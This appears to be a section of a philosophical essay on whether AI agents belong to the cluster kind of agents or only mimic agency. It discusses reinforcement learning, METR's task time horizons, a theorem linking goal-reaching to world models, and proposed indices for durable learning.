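It also follows that two paths can reach the same outcome and still be two kinds. A patient who recovers from a serious illness may come to resemble someone who was never ill, but Serpico and Guala would say she had taken a new path rather than gone back along the old one. Whales came to look like fish without becoming fish, and mammals cannot undo their evolution and start again as fish. On this view, camera eyes look more like two kinds than one. But Serpico and Guala say that membership depends more on what can happen to a thing next than on its past. They also allow that our interests help determine which differences between paths matter.

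### One machine under each rule

Suppose a robot looks after a walled garden. It finds its way around fallen branches, learns which beds dry out first, and decides in winter what to sow in spring. When its battery is low, it goes to its charger. Its learning, models and planning depend on connections that change with use, as an animal's do, although the robot's connections are numbers on a chip. It therefore behaves as an agent does in every respect, but it has no metabolism. If somebody switches it off for a year and then turns it on, it will carry on from where it stopped, whereas a human gardener would die after a year without food.

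| Rule for belonging to one kind | Does the robot belong with animals that plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buckner: at least one shared mechanism behind a good number of properties | Yes, if changeable connections count as one mechanism | They would account for learning, models and planning in both |
| De Canson's rule for diseases, applied to agents: the same underlying mechanism | It depends on the description | Both are networks that learn, but one consists of cells and the other of circuits |
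| Slater: properties that reliably indicate one another | Yes for a psychologist, no for a physiologist | Planning indicates learning in both, but indicates a metabolism only in animals |
| Reydon: a shared functional role | Yes | It does for the garden what a gardener does |
| Serpico and Guala: a shared path through time | Probably not | It came by another route, and engineers can restore it to an earlier state |

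Craver's argument affects the first two rows most, because both verdicts depend on how we individuate mechanisms. That involves choosing where a mechanism begins and ends as well as the level at which we describe it. De Canson asks whether the mechanism of multiple sclerosis starts when immune cells attack myelin or with whatever made them attack. We can likewise ask whether the mechanism of a jay's planning starts with the connections in its brain or with its hunger. If hunger is part of the mechanism, the robot may lack an important part of what makes animals plan.

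Craver proposes that a part belongs to the mechanism of an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part. In birds that store food, the hippocampus passes this test easily, since damage to it makes them worse at finding their stores, and looking for stores makes it more active. The heart does not seem to pass, because stopping a bird's heart stops its planning, but getting the bird to plan probably makes little difference to its heart. By the same reasoning, much of metabolism is a background condition that keeps the brain supplied, as electricity supplies the robot's chip.

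Hunger has a better claim to be part of the mechanism. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food tends to hide less of it, and when the bird carries out its plan and eats what it has hidden, it becomes less hungry. The robot's battery works in a similar way. A low charge changes what the robot plans to do, and carrying out the plan restores the charge. Someone who wants to exclude the robot therefore has to say what hunger contributes besides this loop. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the jay will cease to exist if it fails to eat, while the robot will only stop. That difference is real, but it concerns what the plan is for, and it may have little effect on how either of them plans.

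Slater is right that we want kinds for reliable inferences, and that a mechanism is one way to get them. But his test is hard to apply to something new. Psychologists have watched animals plan and learn in thousands of experiments, whereas the robot has spent a few seasons in one garden. If the robot shares a mechanism with jays, what psychologists know about jays gives them some idea of what it will do in untested conditions. If we know only that its properties have gone together so far, we have much less reason to expect them to go together outside that garden.

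Buckner's rule therefore seems the most useful for an unfamiliar machine, as long as we say at which level the mechanism is shared and make only the predictions that level supports. If the robot and the jay share only connections that change with use, we might expect either to keep visiting a place for a while after it stops being worthwhile. We should not expect fatigue to make the robot plan worse, because fatigue depends on cells.

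Mistakes can help show whether two things work alike, because different processes often give the same right answers. A child and a calculator can both give 56 for 7 × 8. If the child gets it wrong, she may well say 54, which is 6 × 9, because she is searching her memory of the times tables. A calculator with a damaged display might instead show 56 with a stroke missing from the 6.

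## Whether AI systems imitate agency or share it

To judge whether an AI agent shares the properties of agents or only copies them, we need to know how it acquired its abilities. An AI agent is a system that can take on a task, such as repairing a program, and work through the steps by itself. Most AI agents today are built around a large language model, a network that takes in text and produces more text. Their abilities are harder to explain than a calculator's. A calculator gives 56 for 7 × 8 because engineers designed a circuit that multiplies, but nobody wrote the part of the network that plans, if there is one.

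### How AI systems acquire agent-like properties

Developers start with a network of billions of numbers, called parameters, which they set at random. They give it the beginning of a passage of human writing, and it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example "Elephants don't play". An untrained network might give "purple" the highest probability. An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the word that came next in the passage, "chess", and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, the equivalent of roughly two million books.

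This stage, called pre-training, resembles the evolution of hoverflies, in which birds spared the flies that looked most like wasps. The training algorithm favours parameters that predict the next word correctly. The people who wrote the two million books had goals and made plans, so a network that continues their sentences well will write as if it had goals and plans too. If it writes "I want to finish this before lunch", the most likely reason is that people often write such things.

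But predicting words can require more than imitating the surface of the text. Some training text records chess games move by move. A network that keeps track of where the pieces are will predict the next move better than one that has learned only which moves tend to follow which, so training favours parameters that track the position. Pre-training can therefore produce a real internal model, but it doesn't tie that model to a goal such as winning, because the network learns to predict the loser's moves as well as the winner's.

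In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, nobody gives the system the right answer. It acts, its action affects what it meets next, and from time to time it receives a score, called a reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one common method, Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves that estimate in the direction of

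R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has now reached.

Suppose a program is playing a simple game. It can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door, which earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it moves each estimate by half of what the formula gives. The first time it goes through the door, its estimate for the door stays at 0 because its estimate for the chest is still 0. It then opens the chest, and its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. Its estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so from then on it ranks the door above the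 coin, although going through the door has never itself earned a point.

Developers of language models generally use other methods, which also pass credit back from an outcome to the steps that led to it. These methods reward a whole attempt, such as an answer that people preferred or code that passed its tests, and make the steps in that attempt more likely.

Reinforcement learning can link the properties of agents, because a system earns rewards only when it has them in combination. A program that could see the door but not learn what was behind it would do no better than one that always took the coin. But the link may hold only for the tasks developers choose. Butlin describes a system that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, but lost its skill at one game when its developers trained it on another.

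Ordinary software supplies much of what the model itself lacks. Using a model does not change its parameters, so the model keeps no record of earlier work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They describe five kinds of additions to a model: stored notes, ways of breaking a task into steps, ways of checking the output, tools such as a web browser, and other models to work with. The user usually supplies the goal.

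Some of these additions only copy an outward sign of agency. If a program inserts the words "Your goal is to book a flight" every time it runs the model, the agent's persistence comes partly from the program. But the additions also make one another useful. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that mistakes accumulate when nobody is watching. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of going right, a system that never corrects itself will complete a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A system that plans far ahead therefore benefits from checking its work, and one that checks its work benefits from notes on what it has tried. When developers also train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools and notes, they favour models that write notes they can use later. The connection between these abilities is then partly in the model's parameters, not just in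 the software.

### The case that they are mimics

Several people who regard AI systems as mimics base their argument on where the systems' goals come from. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, proposes replacing the name "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and dropping the term "AI agent". He grants that a program can have purposes, some autonomy and a model of part of the world, but he regards it as a tool because its purposes always come from somebody else, such as a programmer or a company. An organism's main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre similarly emphasised, at a symposium in May 2026, that AI agents' goals are externally assigned.

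A sheepdog is a problem for this argument. Breeders gave her the urge to round up sheep and the shepherd tells her which ones, so her goals at work come from other people, yet she is still an agent. At the same symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, who are themselves products of biology and upbringing. Jaeger could correctly reply that the dog also eats, heals and avoids danger for her own sake. But then her self-maintenance is what makes her an agent, and it no longer matters who gave her the urge to herd.

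Jaeger also points out that organisms have no division between software and hardware. A cell's genes and proteins continually rebuild one another, while engineers design computers to keep programs separate from the machines that run them. This difference matters for some predictions, since we can copy a program or restore it to last week's state but cannot do either to a jay. It is less clear that the difference matters for planning, since a jay can still remember where it hid its food after its nerve cells have replaced most of their proteins.

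Jaeger's most testable argument is that programs exist in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined, while organisms have to work out what matters from scarce and misleading information. He concludes that programs can imitate reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but not common sense or the ability to set their own goals, represent what they know in new ways, or deal with ambiguity. He says a purely formal system has no double entendres, but Barandiaran and Almendros note that language models can explain many jokes. Jaeger could answer that the models do this from relations between words, without knowing what the words are about. Even if he is right, that is a claim about how the models explain jokes, not about whether they can. We call a hoverfly a mimic because it lacks a wasp's sting, which we can check. If "mimic" means the same thing here, Jaeger is predicting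 which abilities programs will lack, and his prediction about ambiguity looks too strong.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish the basic agency of a bacterium from the autonomous agency of people who can examine and revise their values. They think current AI systems have neither, and that the goal-directedness of these systems is an "illusion or mimicking" of agency, because designers fix the objectives in advance and the systems do not learn from what happens to them. These reasons may also rule out bacteria as agents. Adler's mutant *E. coli* swam towards sugars they could not use, and it is disputed whether the species learns at all. An AI agent's parameters stay fixed while it works, but its notes and the results of earlier steps change what it does next. Similarly, Henry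 Molaison was still an agent after he lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events.

Formosa and colleagues are more convincing about autonomy. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. But people who never chose their values still act on them, so the comparison supports classifying AI systems as agents without autonomy. Formosa and colleagues also leave open whether future systems could have basic agency without being conscious.

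Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions of the organisational account, which Barandiaran helped to formulate, to language models. A language model fails the condition of individuality, because its own activity did not produce it and does not maintain it. It fails the condition of normativity, because nothing is at stake for it and the measure of error in its training comes from outside. It partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, because a user's prompt starts it but each word it produces becomes part of the text it responds to next. They suggest that, with the right software, it can also change the conditions that shape its later output. They conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent but a "library-that-talks".

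In discussing normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but does not notice them otherwise. This is less true than it was. As they mention, developers now often build checking into "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer and may correct a step that nobody has questioned. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that such a model checks its work against a standard it got from training, and that it will be no worse off if the answer is wrong. This is a good reply if an agent must have something at stake. But that requirement separates the organisational account from its rivals, so their observation gives someone who rejects the requirement no reason to call AI systems mimics.

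Macrine's argument in *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) fits the cluster view better. She points out that until recently, anything that could keep up a fluent conversation was a living body that had to maintain itself. Even a puppet that seemed to talk had a person working it. Human minds therefore came to treat fluent conversation as a sign of such a body. Language models converse fluently without one, and she predicts that people will keep responding to them as agents even when they know better. In cluster terms, fluent conversation used to be good evidence of several other properties in the cluster, but it now has a new cause that does not produce them.

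Macrine's argument shows that fluent conversation no longer indicates self-maintenance, vulnerability or a continuous life. It does not show the same for internal models, which she thinks current AI systems have. She describes language models as highly intelligent systems that generate no goals, and the nematode worm *C. elegans* as a system with little intelligence that does generate them. If she is right, the doubtful link is between modelling the world and having goals.

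Models that learned from human text may still have the mechanisms that produced it. A child may first say "one, two, three" only because she has heard other people say it, but later she can count buttons that nobody has counted before. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a similar argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. They point out that tasks such as working out how to get from Prague to Toronto push people to form accurate beliefs, and that beliefs might likewise help a model predict words. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. These findings support the claim that models represent the world, but they don't establish whether models use those representations to pursue anything.

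### The case that they are members

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong distinguishes two ways of investigating whether artificial systems can act. An architectural approach, like a physiologist's, looks for the right internal mechanism. A behavioural approach, like a field biologist's, looks at whether we need to treat the system as an agent to make sense of what it does. Jaeger and Barandiaran take the architectural approach. List is closer to the behavioural approach, though he also considers what happens inside the system.

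List sets three conditions for free will. A system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A system that meets all three has free will in his practical sense, and meeting the first is enough for agency.

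A self-driving car that brakes for a cyclist illustrates causal control. The car's representation of the cyclist controls the braking if the car would not have braked without it and would still have braked with it in similar circumstances, such as on a wetter road. The exact pattern of electrical activity in the car's chips does not control the braking, because the car would still have braked if the pattern had been slightly different.

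List argues that even if the car's program is deterministic, more than one action is possible at the level where we explain behaviour by beliefs and goals. Many different states of the chips fit the description "there is a cyclist ahead", and some of them may lead the car to brake while others lead it to swerve. He gives a similar answer to people who say that an AI system is only an algorithm. A person is only a collection of cells, but political scientists still have to mention her preferences to explain how she votes.

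List adapts his test for intentional agency from Daniel Dennett, who thought that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. List allows a more cautious reading, on which a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. The old thermostat fails the test because its bending strip explains its behaviour at least as well as a desire for warmth would.

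The best way to predict what an actor playing Hamlet will do on stage is to suppose that he wants to avenge his father. But the actor doesn't want this, and the explanation stops working when the fire alarm goes off. A language model that has learned to play a helpful assistant may also be easy to predict from its character's goals. List could reply that a desire controls an action only if the two go together in other circumstances too, and Hamlet's desire doesn't control what the actor does during a fire. This is right, but it means that successfully predicting a model's behavior in ordinary conversations is weak evidence that it has those goals. We also need to know what it does in situations its role doesn't cover.

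Butlin looks instead at the kind of learning that produced the behaviour. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour that a creature has learned to produce because of what its inner states indicate. A bird that has found red pellets tasty learns to peck when it sees one. But AlexNet, which learned to label photographs, also fits this description. It learned to answer "panda" because some of its inner states correlate with pictures of pandas. Butlin does not think AlexNet is an agent, since its answers do not affect which picture comes next. It cannot learn to do one thing because of what that makes possible later, as the program learned to go through the door for the sake of the chest. On his view, a system is an agent if its behaviour comes from learning that is sensitive to this instrumental value.

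On Butlin's account, planning without learning is not enough for agency. Deep Blue would therefore apparently not be an agent, because its makers gave it the rules of chess and its method of looking ahead. But a system does not stop being an agent when its developers freeze its parameters, because its actions still result from the right sort of learning. The account also implies that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model to look ahead can act for reasons.

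Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models with only pre-training are not agents, because their output during training does not affect what they read next. This reasoning does not apply to a model later trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each step affects the next and the model is rewarded for how the whole task turns out. By Butlin's own standard, such a model seems to qualify as an agent, at least for tasks like those it trained on. He also mentioned that a model good at predicting human replies could take instrumental actions if it could evaluate where a conversation might go.

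Butlin also considers a perfect imitator, a second program trained on a record of what the first does in the game with the chest, so that it gives the same answer in every situation. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because nothing in its training was sensitive to the value of reaching the chest. Here a cluster theorist has reason to disagree. If we stop training both programs, they might have identical parameters, and then everything we learned about how one behaves would also be true of the other. De Canson's rule for diseases would also put them in the same kind, because it ignores the events that led to a mechanism. Butlin accepts that the past matters even in extreme cases, and says that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not at first be an agent.

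His reason is that a history of learning gives a system a standard by which it can succeed or fail. The program that learned to reach the chest has failed if it ends up with the coin, while its imitator has failed only if it departs from the recording. This may be a good account of what it is to have a goal. But for predicting what a system will do next, its history matters only as evidence of how it works now. If developers trained a model by reinforcement learning, its planning and goals are more likely to be tied together. A model that learned from human text may have copied only the results of people's planning, or some of the process as well.

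### Which thing is the candidate

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what "the system" is in a language model. It could be the text, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. People who ask whether an AI is an agent may therefore have different things in mind.

| Candidate | Agent-like properties it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
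| The trained model | Internal models, and tendencies that it acquired in training | It does nothing until somebody runs it |
| One running instance | A particular task, a plan and a record of its steps so far | Memory of anything outside its own text |
| The model with its software | All of the above, with tools and notes that last between sessions | Self-maintenance, and a boundary that engineers did not choose |
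| A group of instances | Several lines of work at once | Unity of purpose, unless something coordinates it |

The properties in the agency cluster are spread across the model, its instances and the software around them. A habit of checking results belongs to the model and is shared by every instance. The goal of repairing a particular program belongs to one instance, since another instance of the same model may be writing a poem at that moment. The agent's memory of last week's work is in the software's notes. A cluster kind needs things in which the properties occur together, so the best candidate for an agent is the model with its software, at work on a task. List also attributes free will to the whole system rather than the computer, just as we attribute it to a person rather than her brain. Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms in the abstract.

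Some of the disagreement over AI agency comes from considering different candidates. When Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model has no memory and only reacts, they are describing the model on its own, and they accept that software partly changes this. List is describing the whole system. But the condition of individuality is still hard to apply. By Craver's test, an AI agent's notes are part of the mechanism of its planning, because changing the notes changes the plan and changing the plan changes what the agent writes down. If engineers replace the model with a newer one but keep the notes and the task, the result may be the same agent with a new model, or it may be a new agent using the old one's notes. A jay doesn't raise this question, because it replaces its own materials a little at a time. Replacing the model also means that what we learned about an AI agent last month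 may not hold this month.

A model may have a million instances running at once, all with the same parameters. If one is helping with a tax form and another with a poem, and neither affects the other, they are no more a single agent than identical twins who live in different cities. But a group of instances could be an agent if one of them divides up a job, gives the parts to others and combines the results. This would follow the philosopher Peter French's argument, described in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), that a corporation is an agent because its organisation and rules turn the acts of many people into decisions of its own.

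Manuel Velasquez argued against French that actions always originate with a corporation's members, who have intentions of their own. This objection is weaker for groups of AI instances. An accountant has a life outside the firm, but an instance that exists only to check one file for errors may have no purpose apart from the group's. The group might then be a better candidate for agency than any of its members.

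### The case that they are borderline

On the cluster view, an AI system can be neither a mimic of agency nor a full member of the kind. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, came close to this view at the 2026 symposium, according to Facal. She found rudimentary forms of identity, influence on the environment and normativity in reinforcement learning systems. These correspond to Barandiaran's three conditions. Such a system is distinct from its environment, changes it and pursues rewards, but its designers drew the boundary, provided its only means of acting on the environment and chose what to reward. She concluded that AI systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.

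Sebo preferred to distinguish minimal, intentional and rational agency rather than ask whether AI systems are "really" agents. This is sensible if we want to know, for example, whether to hold a system responsible for what it does. But if we want to test a system for one capacity and predict another, we still need to know whether the capacities occur together.

People may also call a system "borderline" when nobody knows whether it has the mechanism. A cluster theorist who calls an AI agent borderline in Boyd's stronger sense has to say which part of the mechanism it has.

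Whether AI systems share agency or only imitate it depends on which cluster of properties is meant. Living things share a broad cluster that metabolism and natural selection sustain. Current AI agents have no metabolism and did not evolve by natural selection, so although they may pursue goals, sense and act, they at most mimic this cluster. They have a better claim to the narrower cluster of learning, internal models and planning. In animals, that cluster seems to depend on a network whose connections change with use. An AI model's connections change during training and then stay fixed, but while the agent is working, its notes and the text so far do some of what changing connections do in an animal. The agent therefore seems to have most of the narrower cluster's properties but only some of their usual causes.

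Someone who thinks AI systems are mimics can object that this leaves out the most important part of the mechanism. If a jay's hunger helps produce its planning, and isn't only what the plans are about, then a network that has never needed anything is missing more than half of the mechanism. Nobody has settled whether hunger plays this role in animals, so the objection is a real weakness in the borderline verdict. Those who think AI systems are members of the kind can object that human abilities are also uneven and that people rely on notebooks too. But a person who loses her notebook still remembers a good deal of last week, while an AI agent without its notes remembers none of it.

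Classifying AI systems as borderline agents yields a testable prediction, although critics of the cluster view suspect that the classification fits every result and is therefore worthless. Reinforcement learning ties planning to goals only in the tasks that developers set. A borderline agent should therefore pursue a goal persistently in tasks like those it was trained on, finding new routes when somebody blocks the old ones, and should do so less reliably elsewhere. Equal persistence in unfamiliar tasks would be evidence of full membership. If its persistence disappeared whenever somebody reworded a familiar task, the system would look more like a hoverfly. Testing this requires examining both what a system does and how it does it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins to do this with an agent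 that has to find its way across a grid.

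## What recent evidence shows about the cluster in AI systems

An agent that finds its way across a grid shows persistence in one small, artificial environment. A cluster theorist also needs results for the other properties in the cluster, and a way to tell whether the properties increase and decrease together. Researchers have studied some of these properties in AI systems much more thoroughly than others, and they have good measurements of how long a task an agent can finish.

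### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses this ability as a time horizon, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, a task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR first put it at about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

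METR's long tasks are good evidence about agency because an agent that finishes one has to hold on to a goal, keep track of its own steps and recover from mistakes. A typical long task is like repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not qualify, because METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

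In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizons had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on its earlier, smaller set of tasks. The new tasks also changed the estimates for individual models, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

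In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon rises sharply between two and 30 minutes may have become only slightly better at planning.

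A single number also hides how uneven a model's performance is. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, its chance of success on a randomly chosen task would be 0.5. After one success, its chance of succeeding again on the same task would be 0.83, but its chance on an unrelated task of the same length would still be 0.5.

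The same unevenness appears in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. But agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. The writer Ramez Naam uses similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in messy, real work. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, but METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs.

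METR has since tried to make its tasks messier in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. These results fit Jaeger's view that programs work well only in a small world of well-defined problems better than the evidence on jokes did, although they may show only which tasks developers have trained their models on so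 far.

### Why reaching distant goals requires a model

An agent that finishes long tasks probably has some internal model of what its actions lead to. Researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define it precisely as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. They prove that any agent that can reach enough multi-step goals must contain a world model in this sense.

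Their proof assumes a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent knows which state the world is in and chooses among at least two actions, each of which leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a condition such as "eventually reach the kitchen". Goals can follow one another in a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*, *n*. They can also offer a choice, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer to do it. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

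The method is to offer the agent choices between goals and watch what it does. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, and we don't know how often a push opens it. We let the robot choose between pressing a red button and then getting the door to open on at most *k* of 50 pushes, and pressing a blue button and then getting it to open on more than *k*. A competent robot will press the button for the likelier outcome, so it should press blue when *k* is small and red when *k* is large. If it switches when *k* reaches about 40, we can infer that a push opens the door about 80% of the time, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

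Richens and colleagues showed that the estimate P̂ of a probability *P* obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, *P* is 0.8. If the robot does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 51, the error is at most √(0.32 / (50 × 0.8)), or about 0.09. The limit on the error is 0.32 at depth 5, which is not very informative, and about 0.04 at depth 201. An agent that usually fails must still have an accurate model if it succeeds often enough at very deep goals. But the agent need not know much about rare events. For something that happens one time in a thousand, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.0035, more than three times the event's probability.

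The result does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one, gives no information about the probabilities. An agent that wants the door to open on this push will take the action most likely to open it, whether that action works nine times in ten or one time in ten. This agrees with the evidence from the four organisms, which suggested that a creature can do well at its present task with hardly any model but needs one to plan ahead.

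The theorem links two properties on the candidate list, the ability to reach many distant goals and the possession of a model, by necessity rather than through a sustaining mechanism. A sustaining mechanism is a cause and can fail, as when a foal is born without a leg because something goes wrong in its development. No such failure could leave an agent able to meet Richens and colleagues' conditions without a model. This makes the link useful for prediction, because it must hold in machines as well as in animals. It is less useful for showing that agents form a kind, because it would hold even if no two agents had any mechanism in common. It also means that a checklist should not count the two properties as separate signs of agency.

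The theorem also does not support Davoody Beni's claim that a model of outcomes explains the other properties of agents. It shows that reaching goals requires a model, but a system could have an excellent model of the weather without wanting rain. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model could in principle serve any well-defined goal, including goals the agent never trained for, and they suggest that other abilities might emerge this way. That would be some evidence for Davoody Beni's claim, but it is a conjecture that the theorem does not prove.

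Today's AI agents may not meet the theorem's conditions. An agent repairing a program does not see the whole state of the computer, and its output is partly random. In OpenAI's figures, agents also do well at some goals and badly at others of similar length, so they may not perform as well as the theorem requires on every goal up to a given depth. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition by training agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the world model recovered from its choices was fairly accurate on average and improved as the agent learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, and to less general agents than the original required.

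Neither result shows that an agent uses its model. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in an agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Chai and Railton (*Agency in Humans and AI*, 2025, updated July 2026) think that language models can answer "What if?" questions about new situations, but that this ability is still fairly shallow.

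### Learning that lasts

Animals that plan also retain what they learn, whereas an AI agent depends on its notes from one day to the next. Brett Reynolds, whose *From Checklists to Clusters* treats general intelligence as a cluster kind, wrote in October 2025 that many models would score zero for storing long-term memories. He thinks a zero for memory should count for more than a low score for speed, because a slow system can still build on its experience.

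Reynolds proposes testing AI systems with abilities weighted by how closely each correlates with the others in people and by how much the others depend on it. His sample weights give 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed, while an existing test gives every ability 10%. He also proposes measuring whether abilities persist, since a cluster theorist cares about what keeps them together. He offers three indices, each running from 0 to 1.

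| Index | What the tester does | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Profile stability | Tests ten abilities, then repeats the tests after a delay, with fewer tools or with reworded questions | The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is the same |
| Durable learning | Teaches something, tests it at once, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without notes | The system has forgotten nothing |
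| Error decay | Lets the system try a hard task five times, with a little feedback after each failure | The errors disappear without any setbacks on the way |

To measure durable learning, the tester divides each later score by the score right after the lesson, caps the ratios at 1, and averages them. Suppose a system learns a company's rules for approving expenses. It decides 80% of test cases correctly right after the lesson, 72% a day later, 60% after three days and 48% after a week. The ratios are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, so its durable learning is 0.75.

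An AI agent with fixed parameters and no notes would perform the same after the lesson as before it. If it could already decide 20% of the cases correctly, all three ratios and the index would be 0.25. But this agent has forgotten the whole lesson, so one would expect a score of 0. The formula does not subtract prior ability, so the index includes knowledge that the lesson did not provide.

Profile stability has a similar problem. It depends on the correlation between the first set of scores and the later ones, rescaled so that a correlation of 0 becomes 0.5. A system whose strengths after a delay are unrelated to its earlier strengths would score 0.5, which sounds moderately stable. Because a correlation ignores the overall level, a system that did half as well at everything would score 1. Reynolds notices the second problem and asks testers to report the change in level too.

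He combines the indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that a very low score on one does more damage than it would in an ordinary average. If the other two indices are 0.9, the system that remembered most of the lesson gets 0.85 overall, and the one that forgot everything gets 0.59. The ordinary average for the second would be 0.68. (One of Reynolds's own examples contains a slip. He combines 0.85, 0.71 and 0.68 into 0.72, but his formula gives 0.74.)

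Reynolds's paper is a preprint that reports no measurements of real systems. All its numbers are illustrations, and he asks others to find out what typical scores would be. The paper is useful mainly for its predictions, because he states what would refute them. He predicts, for example, that after a 72-hour break, systems with poor durable learning will lose more of their ability to reason through new problems than systems with good durable learning. This is probably wrong for current models. A person's skills may fade over three days, but a model with fixed parameters doesn't change, so it should do equally well if the tester opens a fresh session both times.

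Another of his predictions is more promising. He says that if developers improve a system's durable learning, its ability to plan and keep using tools should improve more than its general knowledge or speed. That result would be direct evidence that learning helps to sustain planning in AI systems.

Reynolds also distinguishes aids that extend an ability from aids that replace a missing one. A system whose score for retrieving facts falls from 80% to 65% without its database has some ability of its own, while one that falls to 20% was relying on the database. The distinction is useful, but he evaluates the model alone. If the model together with its software is the better candidate for an agent, taking away its notes is more like Henry Molaison's operation than like hiding somebody's notebook. The test would show how much the agent depends on one of its parts, as a jay depends on its hippocampus.

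### Steady preferences and erratic failures

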